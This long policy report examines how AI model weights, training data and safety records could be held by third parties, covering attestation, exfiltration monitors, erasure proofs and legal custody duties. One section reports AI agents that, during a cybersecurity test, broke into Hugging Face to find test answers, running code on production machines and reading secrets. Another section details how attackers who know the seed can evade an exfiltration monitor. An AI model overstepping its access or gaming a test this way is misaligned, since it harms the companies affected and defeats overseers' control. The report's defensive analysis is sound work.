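Attestation can show that the holder has made no extra copy only if several assumptions hold. The manufacturer must have kept its signing keys secret, since anyone who had them could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected chip. The approved software must have no feature or flaw that lets the weights out. The chip must also withstand physical tampering by the cloud company, which has the machine in its own building for as long as it likes. Finally, the holder must never have had the weights in readable form. If it previously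 ran them on unprotected machines, no attestation can show that it kept no copy.

Weights can also remain in a chip's memory after a program finishes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's protected mode for graphics chips, describes how the chip wipes memory before reusing it. In protected mode, a separate security processor that accepts signed commands does the wiping. The software splits large areas of memory into smaller pieces, each with its own signature. The study also found that some of the signals that coordinate the wiping lack this protection, and an attacker might try to manipulate them.

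Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip. Once the weights are loaded, this traffic is mostly prompts and answers, which are small, so a service that rarely reloads its model should slow down only modestly. A company with older chips would spend more because it would have to replace them or add protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that to verify that developers oversee a model's use, governments may need new chips, or may need to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to each existing one.

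According to that report, it is difficult to verify anything about every running copy of a model, and the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, with security that even the developer's own staff can't bypass. Using fewer places reduces the number of people who could make a copy, but it also leaves fewer backups if a data centre burns down. A lab can limit who could copy the weights and still have enough backups by storing encrypted backups in many places and allowing only a few of those places to receive the key.

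### Checking what goes out with the answers

Even a well-protected server has to send answers to users. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of normal-looking answers. The limit on outgoing data from the earlier example would slow the theft but not reveal it.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose regenerating a model's answers on a trusted machine to check them. The random numbers that a model uses to pick each token (a word or part of a word) come from a seed, a starting number that the server commits to in advance. With the same prompt, weights and seed, the trusted machine should pick the same tokens, so a different token is a possible sign of tampering. They tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and concluded that strong protection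 would add very little to the cost of running a model.

Rounding again complicates the comparison, because it can make an honest answer differ from its repeat. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed. Flagging every difference would therefore raise many false alarms. Instead, the researchers collect evidence over many answers and check whether the choice between tokens was close, since rounding can change a close choice but rarely changes a clear one.

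Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes with each answer. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious difference. The monitor could multiply the score by 1.9 after a suspicious answer and by 0.9 after a clean one. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If an attacker's changes raise the share of suspicious answers to 30%, the score typically grows by about 13% per answer and passes 200 after about 45.

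The researchers set the alarm threshold at 200, which gives an honest server at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting it off, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in estimating the honest rate raises this limit to 1%.

When attackers didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated runs for each of the four models, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It never raised the alarm for an honest server. A simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' rules missed all these attacks and went off in every honest run. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues didn't specify how a company should combine evidence from many tokens.

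An attacker who knows the seed can make its changes look more like rounding. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every run in which the attacker leaked about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even though the attacker leaked slightly more, at 0.030 bits per token. Even without an attack, answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain more unexplained differences, which makes an attacker's changes harder to detect.

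At 0.03 bits per token, leaking V4-Pro's roughly 6.9 trillion bits would take around 230 trillion tokens. A server that produced 10,000 tokens a second would need more than 700 years, and a thousand such servers would need almost nine months. But an attacker who already had the encrypted weights would need only the 256-bit decryption key, which could leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates may be slow enough to protect weights but not small secrets. A lab that uses this method should therefore keep the key where the software that writes the answers can't read it.

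The method also requires the trusted machine to have the weights, which adds one more authorised copy to protect. In these experiments, setting up the monitor took 250 honest answers from each model. A company might have to repeat this setup after changing its chips or software, or if its users started asking different kinds of questions. The monitor checks only the model's answers, so it would not detect someone removing a drive or copying the weights over a maintenance connection.

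### Splitting the weights among several holders

A lab can divide its weights so that no single holder has a usable copy. How it divides them depends on whether it worries more about loss or theft.

Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme by the computer scientist Michael Rabin that protects against loss. It splits a file into several pieces so that the file can be rebuilt without all of them. If the lab makes three pieces of V4-Pro and any two suffice, each piece takes up about 433 gigabytes, for a total of 1.3 terabytes. One holder can then go bankrupt without the lab losing the weights. The lab can also run a proof of retrievability with each holder and replace a missing piece before a second one disappears. But every piece contains information about the weights.

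Secret sharing also protects against theft, because it mixes the file with random numbers so that one share by itself reveals nothing. Each share is as large as the original, so three shares of V4-Pro would take up 2.6 terabytes. Encrypting the file and splitting only the key into shares takes far less storage and works almost as well.

All of these schemes, like a split key, fail if enough holders cooperate, and those holders would still pass every test afterwards. The lab's best protection is to choose holders that are unlikely to cooperate, such as companies in different countries with different owners.

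Running a divided model is harder than storing one. A model calculates in stages called layers, so different companies could each run some of the layers and pass the results on. No company would have the complete weights, but each could read its own part, and the companies would have to send results between data centres for every token. A company with most of the layers might also be able to train replacements for the rest at a fraction of the original cost. Cryptographic methods can calculate with secret shares without combining them, but they require so much communication between the holders that a large model becomes much slower and more expensive to run.

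### Proofs of erasure

When a contract ends, the lab wants its weights erased from the holder's machines. A proof of erasure works by filling a machine's memory with other data. In the simplest version, the lab sends as much random data as the memory can hold, and the machine returns a result that it can calculate only if it has stored all of that data. If the result is correct, the memory had no room left for the weights.

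In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven methods of this kind on three small chips of the sort used in sensors and household devices. All the chips could run them, though the slower ones sometimes took several seconds. No method was best in every setting, and connection speed mattered more than earlier research had suggested.

The largest of these chips had 440 kilobytes of memory, and V4-Pro is about two million times that size. Sending enough random data to fill a server with 2 terabytes of memory would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which is tolerable at the end of a contract. Some methods avoid sending so much by having the machine generate the data itself, but one takes time that grows with the square of the memory, and another can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

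Most older methods assume that the machine gets no outside help during the test. A helper could store the random data or do the calculation while the weights stayed where they were. Newer methods time the machine's replies, which rules out a distant helper because it would be too slow, but their guarantee is slightly weaker. In one example, the test shows that 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory has been overwritten, with a one in a thousand chance that a cheating machine passes. Timing is also less useful in a data centre, where the helper can be another server in the same rack.

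Gil-Pons and colleagues aim to remove malicious software from a device, so they don't try to prevent experts from recovering traces of the old data. A lab would also have to worry about disks, which usually have far more space than memory. The proof covers only the machine being tested. The lab could use it to clear a rented server before the next customer arrives, but a copy of the model on a separate drive would remain.

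### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

After an intrusion, a holder has to argue that nobody copied its customers' files, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking a cybersecurity test, apparently expecting to find the answers on the platform.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, but was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. According to a later, more detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and the only customer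 records they had read were technical data about searches.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, besides the five datasets, the agents got into an internal database, stored secrets, groups of production machines and some of the company's source code. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 41 production machines on which the agents had run code and four private code repositories they had downloaded. The agents had complete control of at least one machine.

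None of these accounts lists private model weights among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face said that the intrusion affected no other "customer-facing models", which presumably include customers' private models, although the company didn't say so.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents and compared them with its own logs, and OpenAI investigated separately. The agents were also looking for test answers and had no obvious use for anybody's weights. Still, Hugging Face could analyse only the actions it recovered. According to Dubach, the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Copying V4-Pro over a 1-gigabit connection takes less than two hours.

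Stolen credentials add to the uncertainty, because they may open files that the intruders haven't yet touched. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised its users to change theirs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also been able to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems. If one of those secrets had been the key to a set of encrypted weights, it would have made every copy of the encrypted file readable, including copies that nobody had thought worth guarding.

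## What would a custody rule for model weights require, and would it be worth having?

No test can rule out that a holder has made an extra copy of a lab's weights, so a custody rule would have to rely on legal duties and record-keeping as well as technology. Lawmakers and labs have already written many such duties, but nearly all of them bind the company that trained the model, even when another company holds the files.

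### Who has to protect weights today

Much current policy on weight security goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab could stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal groups and rogue employees, and level 5 stops the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority.

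By December 2025, eleven of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had policies on weight security. Google DeepMind modelled its security levels on RAND's. It recommends level 2 for a model that could help with serious cyberattacks and level 4 for one that could do the work of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for the most dangerous models, but Anthropic won't commit to that alone. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic argues that a lab might fall behind if it accepts such limits and its competitors don't.

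The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed security duties. Companies can choose to follow the code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

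Under the code, a lab must keep an internal registry of every device and location where it stores weights that it hasn't made public. It must encrypt stored weights and set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It may decrypt weights only for legitimate use, in temporary memory, and should run them on attested hardware where appropriate. A lab may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

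The registry resembles a crypto custodian's ledger, but it lists only the copies the lab knows about, and nobody outside the lab has to check it. The code calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The code also binds only the lab, so if a cloud company runs the model, the lab has to use its contract with that company to find out where the copies are.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also covers some safety-relevant assets. A lab must report a theft of weights within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must keep incident records for at least five years, and a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for ten years after the model's release. It doesn't have to keep the weights, and its duty to secure them ends when it publishes or securely deletes them.

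California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for protecting unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis lists this kind of narrowing, to incidents that cause harm, among the changes to the bill. A lab might therefore have to report a leak of weights that hurt no one to the EU but not to California.

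New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law, but requires reports within 72 hours. The Department of Financial Services, which also wrote New York's crypto custody guidance, will administer it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department could probably ask labs for more detail about their custody arrangements, but it seems to have no authority over a holder that has never trained a large model. Legislators removed an early requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

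Both state laws define a developer as someone who has trained a model or started to. A bank that forecloses on a lab's weights has done neither, so it could own a dangerous model without having to secure it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model changes owner. A penalty clause refers more widely to "any person" who operates such a model without a current statement, so the department might argue that a buyer needs one too.

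One American law does apply to holders. It requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and to apply that framework to contractors "developing, deploying, storing, or hosting" AI for the department (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026). The contractors' duty begins only once the department adds the framework to its procurement rules. The framework wouldn't cover OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, because that laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy.

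Labs' own policies sometimes cover weights that someone else holds, but these policies are voluntary, and a lab can strengthen or weaken them at any time. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, required the company to document how a model would meet its security standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The current version commits the company to maintaining or improving that level of protection but allows the specifics to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs among its protections for weights. OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

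The most relevant proposal for holders comes from Anthropic (2026), whose *Advanced AI Framework* is aimed mainly at the US government. It would make any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, even if no one was hurt. It would also require outside evaluators, and others with privileged access they could misuse, to protect the model. That requirement would arguably apply to a cloud company that can read the weights, but the proposal doesn't say so.

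| Source of the duty | Company that trained the model | Company that holds it for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Registry, encryption, reports within five days | Only through its contract with the lab |
| California's SB 53 | Published security framework, reports if someone is hurt | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | Probably none |
| US defence contracts | Future framework, if it supplies the department | Future framework, if it stores or hosts AI for the department |
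| Labs' own policies | Whatever the lab promises | Only through its contract with the lab |
| Anthropic's proposal | Security programme, reports of any theft | Security duties for those with privileged access |

### Which crypto rules carry over

The judgements in the next table are this report's own and don't come from any regulator or published proposal. They are based on the assumption that a holder can copy a file but not a coin.

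| Crypto custody rule | Model weights | Training data | Safety-relevant assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer keeps ownership | Change: settle who owns fine-tuned versions | Change: respect publishers' and individuals' rights | Carries over, if contracts settle who owns test results |
| Separate storage | Carries over, mainly to limit access | Carries over, with a record of each example's source | Carries over |
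| No lending, pledging or other use | Change: also ban extra copies and distillation | Change: also ban resale and unauthorised training | Change: allow agreed safety research |
| Matching the ledger to the wallets | Change: look for extra copies too | Change: look for extra copies too | Carries over as a check for missing files |
| Proof of reserves | Drops out, except to check backups | Drops out, except to check backups | Carries over as a proof of retrievability |
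| Control of keys | Carries over for storage; change for running the model | Drops out where staff must read the data | Carries over, with a spare key |
| Licensed custodians | Change: only for the most capable models | Drops out | Change: require independence from the lab |
| Liability up to market value | Change: a sum agreed in advance | Change: a sum agreed in advance | Change: a fixed penalty |
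| Shared pool in bankruptcy | Drops out: each owner takes its own file | Drops out, unless sources are mixed | Drops out: someone must take over the files |

The rule would not require a licence to hold training data, because so many small firms produce it. If only a few could afford a licence, each would hold data for more labs, and a breach at one firm would expose more labs. The rule would need a fixed penalty for losing safety records, because their market value is close to zero. Without one, an evaluator that lost the only transcripts of a dangerous model's tests would owe almost nothing.

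### Four cases for testing a rule

The three designs below are also original, although each borrows from existing rules. The same four cases show what each one would achieve:

- A small cloud company goes bankrupt with a lab's weights on its disks.
- A lab misses its loan payments, and a bank with a blanket lien wants to sell the lab's weights.
- Hackers copy training data from a contractor that writes chemistry problems for a lab.
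- A lab deletes a retired model and the logs of a test in which the model misbehaved.

### Duties on every third-party holder

One possible law would apply to anyone who holds non-public weights, training data or safety-relevant assets for someone else. The holder would have to:

1. keep a register of every copy and decryption key, and show it to the owner on request;
2. use the files only as the contract allows, and never pledge them;
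3. encrypt stored files, and run weights only on machines whose hardware attestation the owner has accepted;
4. tell the owner about unauthorised access within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt;
5. return the files and delete its copies when the contract ends, or keep them available for 90 days if it goes bankrupt;
6. pay a sum agreed in advance if the files leak through its fault.

The rule would take its register from the EU code and its 72-hour reporting deadline from New York. Like Anthropic's proposal, it would require a report even if no injury had occurred. Weights that anyone can download would be exempt.

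This design helps most when a cloud company goes bankrupt. The trustee would know where the copies were and would have to keep them available. Storing a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro for 90 days costs about $60, though the trustee would also need staff to look after the machines. If the lab controlled the key, it could withhold it from whoever bought the servers. But American bankruptcy law generally stops a company from ending a contract just because the other side has gone bankrupt, and withholding the key might count as ending it. Congress would have to give owners the right to withhold the key, since a state law couldn't override the federal one.

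The bankrupt company probably couldn't pay the agreed sum for a leak, so the law would need to require insurance. Nuclear liability law is a partial model. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant, and that American law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. A similar cap would make holders easier to insure but leave the lab and the public to bear the rest of a large loss.

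The design does little about the bank. American lending law already requires a lender to take reasonable care of collateral in its possession, but that rule suits physical goods better than files. Holder duties would cover the bank while it prepared the sale and any bidder that tested the model. Once the sale closed, the buyer would own the weights and have no custodian's duties. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring anyone who possesses a sufficiently capable model's weights to secure them, whether or not they trained the model. Such a rule has no counterpart in crypto custody, but it would close the gap in the California and New York laws.

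Encryption offers the contractor limited protection because its employees have to read the problems they write. Deleting the problems soon after delivery would help more. If the contractor delivers 20,000 problems a month and keeps everything for two years, hackers can copy 480,000. If it deletes each batch a month after delivery, they can copy roughly 40,000, counting the batch in progress. The lab would have to check each delivery before the contractor deleted it, since it couldn't ask for a second copy later.

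The lab that deletes its own model isn't a third-party holder, so these duties wouldn't apply to it at all.

A large lab may not need such a law, because it can demand the same terms in a contract. Courts may also hold a careless company liable without such a law. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not fitting a radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A judge could reason the same way about a holder that left weights unencrypted. But a contract doesn't bind a bidder or buyer who never signed it. The law would most help owners who can't negotiate their own terms, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a cloud service and usually has to accept the provider's standard contract.

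### Escrow of safety-relevant assets

Another design would require a lab to deposit safety records with an independent agent. The deposit would include evaluation results and transcripts, incident reports, logs of important tests, and the hash of each released model. The lab would add to the deposit at each release and at least every six months, which is how often the EU code generally requires labs to update their reports on their most capable models.

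Commercial software escrow normally protects a paying customer. Here the release conditions would protect the public. The agent would release records only if:

1. a court or regulator ordered it to, for an investigation into a specific incident;
2. the lab couldn't produce a record that the law required it to keep;
3. the lab closed or sold its models, and no successor took over the duty to keep the records.

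If the lab closed, the records would go to a research archive that the lab had named in advance. Researchers would read sensitive material at the archive and couldn't take copies away.

Storing two copies of 500 gigabytes of records would cost about $3,000 over ten years at the cloud prices used earlier. Removing personal information and dangerous technical details would cost much more, because someone would have to review the files. The deposit should therefore leave out ordinary users' conversations unless they are evidence in an incident.

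Escrow is most useful against a lab that deletes its logs, because the escrow agent would still have copies. The EU code already requires labs to keep some of this information, but the lab may hold the only copy. A lab could still leave an embarrassing test out of the deposit, as a dishonest exchange can leave a customer out of its proof of reserves.

If a lab published a daily hash of its logs, it would find it harder to hide later deletions. Each evening the lab would calculate a hash from that day's logs and the previous day's hash, and publish it. If the lab then deleted the logs for 14 March, an investigator would find that the remaining files no longer matched the published hashes. The hashes wouldn't recover the missing logs or reveal a test that nobody had logged. Anthropic's plan to gather logs of all its critical AI development in one place would make such a system easier to run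 and harder for one team to evade.

If a cloud company went bankrupt with the only working copy of a lab's logs, the agent would have everything up to the last deposit. The lab could still lose up to six months of records, so it should deposit logs of serious incidents immediately.

The bank's case needs more careful drafting. American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect because a company has gone bankrupt, so the lab should give the archive a licence at the time of each deposit instead of promising one if the lab fails. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would then give the archive a good argument for keeping its copy. The bank may also have a lien on the records, and if that lien came first, the lab would need the bank's consent. The bank would probably agree, since few buyers would pay for the records.

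Escrow wouldn't prevent the breach at the contractor. It might give the hackers another target, since evaluation records can describe exactly how to get past a model's safeguards. The escrow agent should encrypt these records, keep them offline, and split the key with the archive. The agent would have to open each deposit once to check that the lab hadn't sent empty or unreadable files.

A government could also demand the records when the release conditions haven't been met. It might find an escrow agent easier to pressure than a lab, because the agent has less money at stake and may hold records from several labs. Splitting the key with an archive in another country would help, though it might delay a legitimate investigation. Labs have some protection under the US Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court ruled that trade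 secrets can be property, and that the government must pay for them if it takes them. But it held that a company can't claim compensation for a disclosure that the law allowed when the company submitted its data. An escrow law should therefore state every release condition before labs make their first deposit.

### Periodic outside attestation

Outside examiners could also report regularly on how labs and holders look after their files. Labs' ordinary security audits already provide a template. OpenAI's framework mentions SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant reports on whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. An audit of this kind suits weights better than a snapshot of reserves, because an engineer can copy a model in a few hours.

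Under this design, an examiner would visit at least once a year, with some checks unannounced, and report on four claims:

- The copies and keys in the register are where the register says they are.
- Export logs and records of key releases contain no unexplained copying.
- Every old model and record from the last inventory is still retrievable.
- The company has disclosed every lien that might cover the files.

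The examiner would use proofs of retrievability for old models and hardware attestation for running ones. Because the examiner can't establish that no extra copies exist, the report should state only that the examiner found no evidence of any. As with proof of reserves, customers may read a narrow report as a general guarantee, and the holder has a marketing incentive to encourage that reading.

In the first case, the lab might learn from the report that the cloud company had pledged all its servers. It wouldn't learn that the company was about to run out of cash unless the examiner also reviewed the company's finances. After the bankruptcy, a recent list of copies would help the trustee find the weights.

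A report showing that a hospital and three cloud companies had copies of the model might also deter the bank from lending on the assumption that nobody else had it. The report wouldn't stop a foreclosure sale. A security test of the contractor could find weak passwords or unnecessary access, but malicious code like that in the Mercor breach might arrive soon after the test.

Comparing inventories would catch some deletions by the lab. If the March list has 14 retired models and the September list has 13, the lab would have to explain the difference. But unless a law requires the lab to keep old models, it would only have to say that it deleted one. Attestation and a duty to preserve would therefore work much better together than separately.

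The lab shouldn't choose the examiner freely, because it would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's proposal addresses the same problem for the people who evaluate a model's risks. Under it, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to labs, and a common industry fund could pay them. Both ideas would suit custody examiners. An examiner should also read the register on the lab's premises and leave without a copy, because a list of every machine and key would be very useful to a thief.

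Attestation would burden small companies more than large ones. If it cost about $434,000 a year, the SEC's estimate for adviser self-custody, a lab that had spent $300 million on training would pay about 0.14% of that amount each year. A data contractor with $5 million in revenue would pay almost 9% of its revenue. Small contractors should therefore need only a basic security check, with full examinations reserved for companies that hold the most capable models.

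### Should an outside custodian hold the weights?

Some advocates of stricter control might go further and want an independent custodian to hold a lab's most dangerous weights. FTX shows the appeal, since a custodian that Bankman-Fried didn't control could have blocked withdrawals to Alameda.

A crypto custodian can refuse a transfer because the customer no longer controls the coins, but a lab needs its weights every day to serve users and train new models. If the lab gave a custodian a copy, it would still have a working copy of its own, which it could sell, pledge or misuse. To have a real veto, the custodian would have to run all of the lab's machines, which would make it a cloud company with unusual power over its customer.

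The extra copy also gives thieves another target. Suppose each place with usable weights has a 1% chance of a theft each year, independently of the others. With three such places, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Adding a custodian as a fourth raises it to 33%, even if the custodian is as careful as the others. The 1% is only an illustration, but another copy would increase the risk at any rate above zero.

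Finding a neutral custodian would be difficult. The big cloud providers are best equipped to protect and run large models, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own. A bank or an escrow company would have no competing model but little experience defending models against foreign intelligence services. A government custodian might want to use the model for its own purposes, and the developer would struggle to find out whether it had, as OpenAI would at Los Alamos.

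Labs also have strong reasons to guard their own weights, since a leak could destroy much of the value of a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had already begun to strengthen the protection and encryption of weights during Astra's development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

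That incentive is limited because a lab bears its own commercial loss from a theft but only a small part of the harm to everyone else, such as the victims of cyberattacks that use the stolen model. Anthropic's refusal to commit to level 4 unilaterally suggests that competition also limits security. A rule requiring every leading lab to meet the same standard would address both problems without making anyone hand over a copy of the weights.

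The case for an outside custodian is stronger once a lab has retired a model. The lab no longer needs the weights every day, may be tempted to delete them, and might go bankrupt while holding the only copy. A custodian could store the weights encrypted, with the key split between the lab and a research archive and a spare share held elsewhere. Neither the custodian nor a thief in its data centre could then run the model.

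The EU code offers a test for when this becomes reasonably safe, because it exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would then gain little from the old weights, while researchers might still need them. If open models continue to trail closed ones by months rather than years, many models will pass this test around the time their labs retire them. A model with an unusual skill, such as designing pathogens, might not, and its weights should stay under the stricter rules until open models match that skill too.
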